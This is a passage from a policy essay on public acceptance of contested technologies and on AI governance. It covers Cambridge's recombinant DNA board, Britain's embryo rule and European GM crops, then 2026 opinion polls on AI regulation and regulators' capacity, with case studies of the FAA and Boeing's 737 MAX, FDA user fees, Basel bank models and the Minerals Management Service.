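Biotechnology usually has no single site, so it is less obvious whom to ask. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, is an exception. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about creating dangerous microbes and called for a pause. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California, with almost nobody from outside the life sciences, and proposed safety rules that became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976.

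On the evening the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge held a public hearing. The laboratories were in the middle of his city, and he argued that everyone the research might affect should take part in the debate. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a review board of scientists, doctors, officials and other residents then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. The city could ban the research if the board failed to agree on rules that satisfied the city council. The board asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the council passed an ordinance in February 1977.

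Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the necessary trust. That is plausible, but companies would have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway, and we can't observe how Cambridge would have developed without the hearings. It is safer to conclude that a citizens' board backed by a real threat did not stifle the research, as many scientists had feared.

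Britain faced a harder disagreement over research on human embryos, because some people regard an embryo as a person, and safety measures can't address that objection. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing licensed research on embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Three of its sixteen members opposed any such research. Parliament debated the issue for six years, then wrote the limit into law in 1990 and created a new licensing authority.

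The limit on embryo research worked without anyone having to change their view of embryos. Opponents failed to stop the research, but they gained a criminal prohibition with a boundary that anyone can understand because it is counted in days. A compromise is also easier to accept when one side gives up something it cannot yet use, and the limit barely restricted scientists at the time because nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory much beyond a week.

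European resistance to genetically modified crops took the opposite course. The first large shipments of modified American soya arrived in 1996, mixed with ordinary soya and often unlabelled. That same year, the British government admitted a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness, and few shoppers were inclined to believe official assurances about food. The crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had no reason of their own to want them. Supermarkets began to drop modified ingredients, and from 1998 the European Union approved no new modified crops for about six years.

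In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. The ruling did little to get the crops planted in Europe. A 2015 law let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them banned it in all or part of their territory. The European approval system had scientists, procedures and legal authority throughout, but it could not make shops stock the products or governments welcome them.

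### Who was asked, and what they could refuse

| Case | Who decided, and when | Power to refuse | Who would bear the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | All Austrian voters, once the plant was finished | Full | Mainly people near the plant | Refused in 1978 |
| Wellenberg | Voters of the canton, before construction | Full, until parliament abolished the veto | The host town and the villages around it | Refused in 1995 and 2002 |
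| Yucca Mountain | Congress, which had already picked the site | Nevada could object, and Congress could overrule it | Nevada | Halted after the licence application of 2008 |
| Eurajoki | The town council, before the final choice of site | Full | A town that already had reactors | Accepted in 2000 |
| Cambridge | A citizens' board and the city council, early in the research | Full, within the city | Laboratory staff and neighbours | Accepted with conditions in 1977 |
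| Embryo research in Britain | A committee and then Parliament | Full | Embryos, if they count as persons | Accepted with a limit in 1990 |
| Modified crops in Europe | Regulators at first, then shoppers and governments | Shoppers could always refuse, governments fully from 2015 | Shoppers and the countryside | Mostly refused |

Seven cases, all of them famous, are not enough to isolate a single cause, but they do count against some simple advice. Asking early helps less than one might expect, since Nidwalden voted no twice before anyone had dug a tunnel. A right to refuse doesn't produce approval either, but it seems to affect how long a decision lasts. Eurajoki's approval has held for more than 25 years, partly because nobody could say that Helsinki had imposed the repository, whereas the decision to overrule Nevada lasted less than a decade.

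The cases of acceptance and refusal differ more clearly in whether the people who bore the risk also got the benefit. Eurajoki had jobs and taxes from its reactors, and Cambridge had its universities. People in Dallenwil and Nevada, and shoppers in Europe, could see a risk to themselves and a benefit to somebody else. Austria fits this pattern less well, because the whole country would have used the electricity. Compensation can give the people who bear the risk a share of the benefit, but Dallenwil's second vote suggests that it has to come before they have taken sides.

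No fixed share of the public has to consent for an institution to work. Mill's test was whether people are unwilling enough to put up an insurmountable obstacle, which depends on which groups can block the institution and how long it must withstand them. A national majority was not enough for Yucca Mountain because one determined state could wait for a friendly president. An intense minority therefore matters more in a project that takes forty years than in one that takes two. In Austria, a majority of less than one percentage point was enough to stop a reactor.

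This answer covers only what an institution needs in order to work, and it leaves out people who bear a risk but cannot block anything, such as the residents of Engelberg or the generations who will live above the waste. An institution can work smoothly despite their objections, or before they are born, and still lack the right to decide for them.

### Whether acceptance comes after success

Public acceptance may be more a result of an institution's success than a cause of it. People get used to an institution that works, and surveys taken afterwards will show that they approve. If so, reformers would not win approval by waiting for it, because it would come only after they had acted.

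Experience with a technology can build acceptance of it. Eurajoki accepted the repository after some twenty years with the reactors. Jalonen (2014) attributes the vote to people being used to nuclear facilities and benefiting from them, and to the trust the facilities had created by serving well. Opposition can also grow after a refusal. Austrians split almost evenly in 1978, but *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* reports that rejecting nuclear technology has since become part of the national identity, and that people give the dispute over Zwentendorf as one of the reasons. In Nidwalden, opposition grew from 52 to 80 percent while nothing happened at the mountain.

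Research on fair procedures has the same difficulty in separating cause from effect. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) combined 69 samples totalling 50,814 respondents. People who thought officials had acted fairly also had a better opinion of politicians and political institutions. The link was stronger for institutions than for particular decisions, so a fair hearing may improve people's opinion of the agency that holds it more than it increases support for the agency's proposed site. But the influence may also run the other way. One of the Scottish studies the paper cites found that people who already trusted political institutions judged the parliament's petition process to be fairer.

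The objection fails for institutions that never get started. Voters stopped the Zwentendorf plant from opening, so it had no chance to gain acceptance by running safely. Residents of Wolfenschiessen said yes without a nuclear facility of their own to judge by, and Cambridge settled its rules before it had an established biotechnology industry. Success elsewhere does not reliably build acceptance either. Farmers in the Americas have grown modified crops on a vast scale since the 1990s, yet most European governments were still keeping them out two decades later. Failures elsewhere seem to affect acceptance more, as Chernobyl did in Austria.

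Success can therefore deepen acceptance, but some acceptance has to come first, based on something other than the new institution's own record. In Eurajoki, where no canister has yet been buried in the repository, acceptance rested on the record of the reactors next door.

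## What the public accepts in the governance of AI

AI regulators are too new to have much of a record, so public acceptance of them has to rest on something else. Surveys are the main evidence of what that might be, but they are easy to misread because commentators often treat worry about AI, support for regulating it and trust in a particular regulator as the same thing. Many Americans seem to fear AI and want strict rules, but doubt that anyone in Washington is fit to write them.

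### Worry about AI

In late September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought it was too fast and 8 percent too slow. The share who thought it was too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

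Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February but also let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) still reports that 63 percent chose "too quickly". The extra option seems to have drawn mainly people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow. This is evidence that most people who say "too fast" hold a real opinion, though the polls were seven months apart.

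Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. Each found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on which answers respondents could choose. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good.

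Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the "more concerned" share rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points of that since. The models improved enormously over those three years, so opinion apparently does not track what AI can do.

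Some of the worry is about extreme risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This wording is easy to agree with, since even a person who put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

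Attitudes to AI are different elsewhere. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness about equally common, often in the same people. People in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which positive feelings towards AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Neither result is strong evidence about support for regulation, because people can enjoy a product and still want it inspected.

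### The wish for regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate it, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 80 percent said regulation should put protecting the public interest first and 19 percent said it should put promoting innovation first.

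Few polls compare one design for an institution with another. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest. In June, 1,007 likely voters chose between policy options, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular option. The institute favours regulation and wrote the options itself, so the margins deserve less weight than the ranking, which fits what the other pollsters found.

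Most of these questions mention no drawback, which makes it easy to agree. An exception is Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent were in favour. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them a slowdown is another reason to say yes.

Fewer people support a new data centre near them when it would raise their energy bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll about these centres, which are large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. At first, 37 percent of respondents said they would support a new one in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

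AI rules could burden people directly, as a new data centre can. They might delay products, raise subscription prices or require companies to monitor what their customers type. Half of American adults now use chatbots, so many voters would notice. Monitoring is the most awkward of these burdens, because people most fear others misusing AI, and catching misuse means watching users. As with the seat belt interlock, people may support the aim and still reject a measure that intrudes on them, and pollsters have seldom tested this for AI. The 86 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the public would accept rules for companies, but weak evidence about whether it would accept rules that affect users directly.

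### Whom people trust to govern AI

Far more people want rules for AI than trust the government or companies with it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

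Distrust of government depends partly on who is in office. In a 2025 Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, IT-Online reports. But a larger part of the distrust seems to be about competence. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, almost the same share as in 2023, when Democrats held the White House.

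Pollsters have also asked who should govern AI, and the answers vary with the question. Besides the May poll, Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Gallup and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, each worded the question differently.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
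| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Who should oversee AI, one answer only | Tech industry 28 percent, state governments 26, Congress 24, the president 11 |
| Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | Who should have a great deal of responsibility, several answers possible | Tech industry 54 percent, federal government 51, state governments 39 |
| Gallup | Who should write the rules, several answers possible | US government 54 percent, companies together 53, each company for itself 16 |
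| Future of Life Institute | Who should determine how advanced AI develops | International scientific organisations, then national regulators, then independent scientific organisations, then technology companies |

The industry does surprisingly well among respondents, given that three quarters of the public distrust its leaders. Some respondents may mean that companies have a duty to fix the problems they cause, which is compatible with distrusting them. Others may think that nobody else understands the technology.

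When a poll includes independent experts as an option, they get the most support. In Gallup's survey, 72 percent wanted them to test the safety of AI systems before release. This result is useful for designing an institution, but it slightly overstates the support a real expert body would have, because a hypothetical one has made no unpopular decisions. A real one would also get its powers and budget from the legislators whom people distrust.

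International bodies face a further difficulty, because a global regulator visibly led by the European Union, the United States or China would start with many people against it. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53 percent of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. People mostly trusted their own country more than any of the three, according to *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025). The ranking also depends on which countries take part. Pew's 2026 survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Pakistan, Bangladesh and Malaysia among those where people trusted China more than the United States.

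American voters are closely divided on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, 51 percent wanted it to coordinate and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. No other question about governing AI in these polls divided the parties as clearly.

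Better performance may not remove the distrust. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people care about who has the right to set the rules as well as whether the rules work. Social media companies gave billions of people a way to publish and still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge of speech. Abiri recommends that AI rules come from bodies a country already treats as authoritative, take a form ordinary people can follow, and include a real chance to challenge decisions. This advice is harder to apply in the United States, where the obvious choice of body is the federal government, which two thirds of adults distrust on this subject. The right to challenge decisions looks more promising there because it requires less trust to begin with.

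### Elections and data centres

Opinion on AI has begun to affect American politics. Five weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concern over AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited by the Financial Times and summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such surveys can show that Democratic voters cared about AI, but they are poor evidence that it changed anyone's vote, particularly in a year when the president's approval rating was 34 percent.

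Voters also did not clearly regard the Democrats as the party to govern AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, the Democrats led the Republicans on the issue by 42 percent to 29. In AP-NORC's poll from the same month, they led by only 23 percent to 21, and 39 percent said that neither party could be trusted. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. This probably explains much of the gap between the polls, because many people name a party they don't trust when pressed to choose.

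Some of the public's discontent with AI is directed at local data centres. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Radde, 2026) counts more than 1,500 in development, mostly in the countryside and particularly in the South and Midwest. Most Americans oppose building more, according to an October survey reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026). *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that opposition to local construction had jumped since the previous December, amid worries about energy and water.

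Rural counties are in much the same position as Dallenwil, the village next to the proposed Swiss waste repository. They get the data centre and perhaps higher electricity bills, while most of the benefit goes to companies and users elsewhere. But blocking a data centre does little to govern AI, since the developer can build in the next county. It also lets politicians look tough on AI without setting up an agency, so the strongest public feeling about AI may be going into fights that leave the models unregulated.

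### Citizens' assemblies

Some governments have asked small groups of ordinary people to study AI and make recommendations. Taiwan has the clearest example of a government acting on such recommendations. In March 2024, its digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly chosen people online to discuss scam advertisements, many of which used AI to fake celebrities' faces. The participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers' identities and share liability for victims' losses. That summer, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties.

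In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did something similar on a smaller scale. It asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system's behaviour, and trained an experimental model on the results. The company decided which suggestions to keep, and later added one, on respect for people with disabilities, to the list of principles it used for Claude.

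American assemblies have achieved less. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists panels in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah, but credits neither with a change in the law. Rose concedes that officials easily kept many early efforts away from real decisions. He still expects assemblies to rebuild trust, and points out that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as it adopted such methods. The figures come from Audrey Tang, the minister who introduced these methods. Taiwan also had mass protests and a different governing party in 2014, and it handled the first year of the pandemic well in 2020, so the assemblies can account for only part of the increase.

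The Cambridge review board on genetic research had more influence because the city could ban the work, and Taiwan's assembly did because a minister wanted a law. Without that kind of legal power or political support, an assembly on AI mostly serves as a thorough survey of public opinion.

### Is the public in the way?

Opposition to national rules on AI companies comes from political leaders rather than the public. In the United States, one of the countries most worried about AI, majorities in both parties say the government has done too little to regulate it. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage, although 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

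Distrust of the people who would run an institution is a weakness, but it is not yet an obstacle to creating one, because Americans who doubt that Washington can regulate AI still want it to try. Distrust is likely to matter later, when the regulator blocks a popular product or misses a dangerous one and needs people to give it the benefit of the doubt. Acceptance is less certain for an international body, on which American voters are split, and for any scheme that monitors users.

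A less encouraging reading is that concern about AI is widespread but not strong. Boudreau found that only 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, far fewer than named the cost of living, though the share had more than doubled since December. A Pew researcher told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that on some questions about a fifth of respondents answer "not sure". Most of Boudreau's respondents disliked data centres, but a majority also used AI at least once a day.

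The evidence for this reading is good, but shallow support threatens an institution's strength more than its existence. It becomes a problem when a small group cares a great deal, as the letter-writers did in 1974, or as AI companies do whenever a bill would cost them money. Voters who rank AI well below grocery prices may let Congress create a regulator and then fail to notice when Congress cuts the regulator's budget.

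## Governing capacity: what it consists of and how it fails

Governing capacity rests on authority, information, skills, money, independence and speed. When a legislature cuts a regulator's budget, this capacity shrinks. The regulator keeps its legal powers but may no longer be able to use them. The loss is hard to see from outside because an agency that cannot do its work still has offices and a director, and still publishes an annual report.

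### Legal power, expertise and the strength of the state

Legal power is only one part of capacity. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* points out that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to judge whether the company has complied.

A regulator also needs the legal authority to act on what it knows. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work and with a record of some 45,000 pages. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown, as the law required, that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. Congress did not remove that requirement until 2016.

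Governing capacity also differs from the general strength of a state. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, which lets rulers act without negotiating with the rest of society, from infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions throughout the territory. A dictator can have a lot of despotic power but little infrastructural power. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, builds on infrastructural power and defines governance as a government's "ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services". He leaves democracy out of the definition so that researchers can study whether democracy improves governance.

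Fukuyama warns against giving a whole country a single score for governing capacity. Brazil's government has "islands of excellence" that an average would hide, and researchers there have measured more than 300 federal agencies separately. A strong state can also contain a weak agency. Most of the failures below happened in the United States, which has one of the most capable governments in the world.

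He also rejects results as a measure of capacity. Two equally capable regulators can get different results if one of them faces a society better organised to resist. Results are an even poorer measure of capacity to govern powerful technologies, because disasters are rare and an agency can be unable to do its work for years before an accident exposes it.

### Why the parts do not make up for each other

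| Part of capacity | What it means in practice | What happens if only this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Legal power to demand facts, stop an activity and impose penalties | The agency knows about a danger and cannot act |
| Information | Facts about what companies are doing, which the agency can check for itself | The agency judges a description that the company wrote |
| Skills | Staff who can tell a sound design or analysis from a bad one | The agency approves things it does not understand |
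| Money | A budget large and steady enough to hire people and send them out | Good staff check a small fraction of what they should |
| Independence | Freedom to reach conclusions that companies or politicians dislike | Staff find the problem and their managers overrule them |
| Speed | Decisions that come while they can still make a difference | Harm happens first, or useful products wait for years |

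To stop a dangerous product, an agency usually has to obtain the relevant facts, understand them, reach an honest decision and act in time. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of managing each step, given that it managed the ones before. Its chance of stopping the product is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. If its staff have only a 10 percent chance of understanding the facts, that chance falls to about 7 percent, and making every other step perfect would raise it only to 10 percent.

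The model is a simplification, because an agency can often use one part of its capacity to build another, for example by spending money on engineers or using legal powers to obtain documents. But this takes time, and it works only if somebody notices which part is missing. Until the agency builds that part, adding to the others achieves little.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner. For more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf, because they know their products best and the agency has too few engineers. Under a scheme it set up in 2005, a large manufacturer can appoint and manage a unit of these employees.

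Boeing had such a unit when the FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight control software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could set MCAS off repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

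*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how much of the approval work Boeing did itself. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation was meant to cover familiar, low-risk work so that the agency's engineers could concentrate on anything new. MCAS was new, and the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents about it, but later delegated those too.

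The FAA was short of skilled people. Its Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. The FAA had two technical staff on each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so following it more closely would not have fixed the problem.

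Neither the representatives nor the FAA had much independence from Boeing. Boeing paid and supervised the representatives, and in an internal survey in November 2016, 39 percent of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". Individual representatives had previously dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but under the new arrangement Boeing managers passed messages between them. This saved the agency time but made it less likely to hear about an engineer's doubts. Senior FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for instance over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

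The House committee's staff thought that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. This was a judgement made in hindsight by one party's staff, but the inspector general and an international panel of aviation authorities also found that the agency had not understood the system. The agency would have needed both enough engineers who understood the system and managers willing to act on their warnings.

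### User fees at the FDA

In the late 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had strong legal powers and expert reviewers, but too few reviewers. Companies often waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug. In 1988 people with AIDS and their supporters surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay a fee with each application. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90 percent of standard applications within twelve months. The fees paid for about 600 additional staff, and the agency met its targets. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

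The objection is that the FDA now depends on the companies it regulates, which pay for roughly two thirds of its work on human medicines. A company pays the same fee whether the agency approves or rejects its drug, so the fee does not buy approval. Companies have more influence over the terms of the system, because the law authorizing the fees expires every five years and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose a large part of its staff.

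The early versions of the law show the effect of this influence. They barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, a restriction Congress began to relax only in 2002. Companies paid for the faster reviews they wanted, while the search for side effects among patients had to rely on scarce public money. The fees therefore sped up reviews but gave the agency little more information about the drugs.

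Evidence that the fees made drugs less safe is mixed. The auditors found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1 percent in the eight years before the law to 3.5 percent in the eight years after it. There were nine withdrawals instead of six, among a larger number of drugs, so the increase could easily be chance. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than comparable drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, the deadlines caused the harm, and a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines would have the same problem. Carpenter and other colleagues had earlier found that approval times depended mainly on how many staff the FDA had and much less on who paid them.

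Fees were a reasonable way to fund an agency that was short of money but already had skilled staff and a reputation to protect. They would be riskier for a new regulator that had neither, particularly if companies could stop paying when they disliked its decisions.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulation shows what happens when the regulated companies control the information. Supervisors require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the international standards of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, the basic calculation was:

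required capital = 8 percent × risk weight × amount lent

The committee's first standard, from 1988, gave most home mortgages a risk weight of 50 percent, so a bank with £100 million of mortgages needed £4 million of capital. Its second standard, Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. If a bank's model gave the same mortgages a weight of 15 percent, the bank needed only £1.2 million. It could lend the difference or pay it to shareholders, so it had a reason to prefer models that produced low weights.

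Supervisors had to approve these models but had little to compare them with. A model's forecasts were based on the bank's own records of past losses, and in good years there were few losses to test them against. Supervisors could check that the method was reasonable and documented without knowing whether the forecasts were right.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, received its supervisor's approval for its models in June 2007. Because it now needed less capital, it announced a 30 percent increase in its dividend the following month. In September savers queued outside its branches to withdraw their money. The models did not directly cause the failure, which happened because Northern Rock could no longer borrow in the markets. But the approval had encouraged it to plan larger payments to shareholders weeks before it needed a rescue.

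Later research found that banks' risk estimates were unreliable. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a test in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, the choice of model alone could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and underreported it more when they had more to gain.

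Sending more staff into the banks did not solve this. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that halved the measured risk of one investment office. The bank's main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners there, and the bank had told them to expect a large fall in measured risk. A Senate investigation found that they did not question it. The office later lost more than $6 billion. The examiners had the relevant information, so their failure was at least partly one of skill or attention.

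In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a cruder safeguard, under which banks can still use models but the resulting risk-weighted total may not fall below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. This fits Fukuyama's argument that highly capable officials should have more discretion and less capable ones tighter rules. Basel II had given supervisors wide discretion over a question they were poorly equipped to answer. Simple formulas treat some safe loans like risky ones, which encourages banks to make the risky ones, but a supervisor can check whether a bank has obeyed the formula.

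### One agency for oil revenue and drilling safety

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules on the same companies. It brought in about $13 billion a year. On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed eleven people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

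The national commission on the disaster reported in 2011 that revenue had dominated the agency's work. The agency's former directors said that royalty questions had taken up most of their time. Its budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater drilling was expanding. In 2010 the department's acting inspector general told Congress that about 60 inspectors covered nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. The agency had proposed in 1991 to require companies to run safety management systems, but after the industry objected, it left them voluntary until the blowout.

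Fukuyama describes how contradictory mandates damage an agency. He argues that the passenger railway Amtrak might become efficient and profitable if Congress did not also require it to serve thinly populated areas. An agency with conflicting duties has to neglect one of them, and it tends to neglect the one whose results are harder to see. At the Minerals Management Service, for example, revenue was easy to see, but nobody could count the blowouts the agency had prevented.

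After the spill, the Interior Department divided the agency into three, with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Britain had already taken offshore safety away from its energy department after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Norway had created a separate safety authority in 2004.

A single mandate does not guarantee independence, however. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, yet some twenty years later its managers were still siding with Boeing against their own specialists. A body that deals only with safety may also be too cautious, because people blame it for accidents and seldom for delays. When safety and revenue duties are split between agencies, ministers and legislators have to weigh oil revenue against the risk of a blowout, and they have to do so more openly than the head of a single agency allocating staff time.

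### Agencies that only look capable

A government can create the appearance of capacity much faster than capacity itself. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere, which hides a lack of function. They study public services and finances in poor countries, but the idea applies to regulators too.

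In the Solomon Islands, foreign aid paid for a modern, multimillion-dollar courthouse. Officials used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique adopted budget laws and an information system that compared well with almost any in Africa, but on a standard international assessment it averaged a B for its changes on paper and a C for practice. Officials in the ministries told researchers that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

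Mimicry lasts because it is rewarded: donors, legislators and journalists can see a new law or office quickly, whereas competent work takes years to show. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, in *Looking like a state*, write that "looks like" comes to substitute for "does". A country could copy the FDA's statute and organisation chart within a year, but it would take much longer to train reviewers who can reanalyse a company's raw data and find what the company missed.

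Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews accept that copying works for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines. A small country can also sensibly rely on a larger regulator's approval of a drug, as long as it doesn't pretend to have checked the drug itself.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps?*, argue that when a government gives a new agency too many tasks, or tasks that are too hard, before it is ready, the agency's capability can weaken or even collapse. They call this premature load bearing, and it can damage an agency that is making real progress. Overworked staff turn to whatever they can finish quickly and have no time to learn the harder parts of the job, and the best of them may leave.

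This happens in rich countries as well. The FDA opened a centre for tobacco products in 2009 and gave it responsibility for e-cigarettes in 2016. After a court set a deadline for applications, companies asked the agency in 2020 to approve more than 6.5 million products, and it had a year to decide. By September 2021 it had acted on 93 percent of them, but about 4.5 million of those came from a single company, which the FDA turned away with one letter because its application was incomplete. The agency had still not decided on several of the best-selling brands.

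The FDA's drug reviewers absorbed about 600 new colleagues in five years because experienced people were there to train them, and their deadlines tightened in stages. A new body, by contrast, has no experienced staff to train its recruits. Fukuyama thinks that governments cannot raise an agency's capacity quickly, so in the short run they should adjust how much discretion it has. They can also limit its early work to the few products that could do the most harm.

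### What a regulator loses when it delegates

Delegating to industry can seem to solve all these shortages. A company's engineers know its product better than any outsider could, and the company pays them salaries that a government usually cannot match. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for these reasons. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

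The safety record is the best argument for delegation. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when delegation was heavy and they operated more than ten million flights a year. A system that let manufacturers approve whatever they liked would probably not have done so well. However, most of the planes in the air were older designs, and airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also deserve credit. The record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but it is weaker evidence about whether delegation can catch a dangerous fault in a new design.

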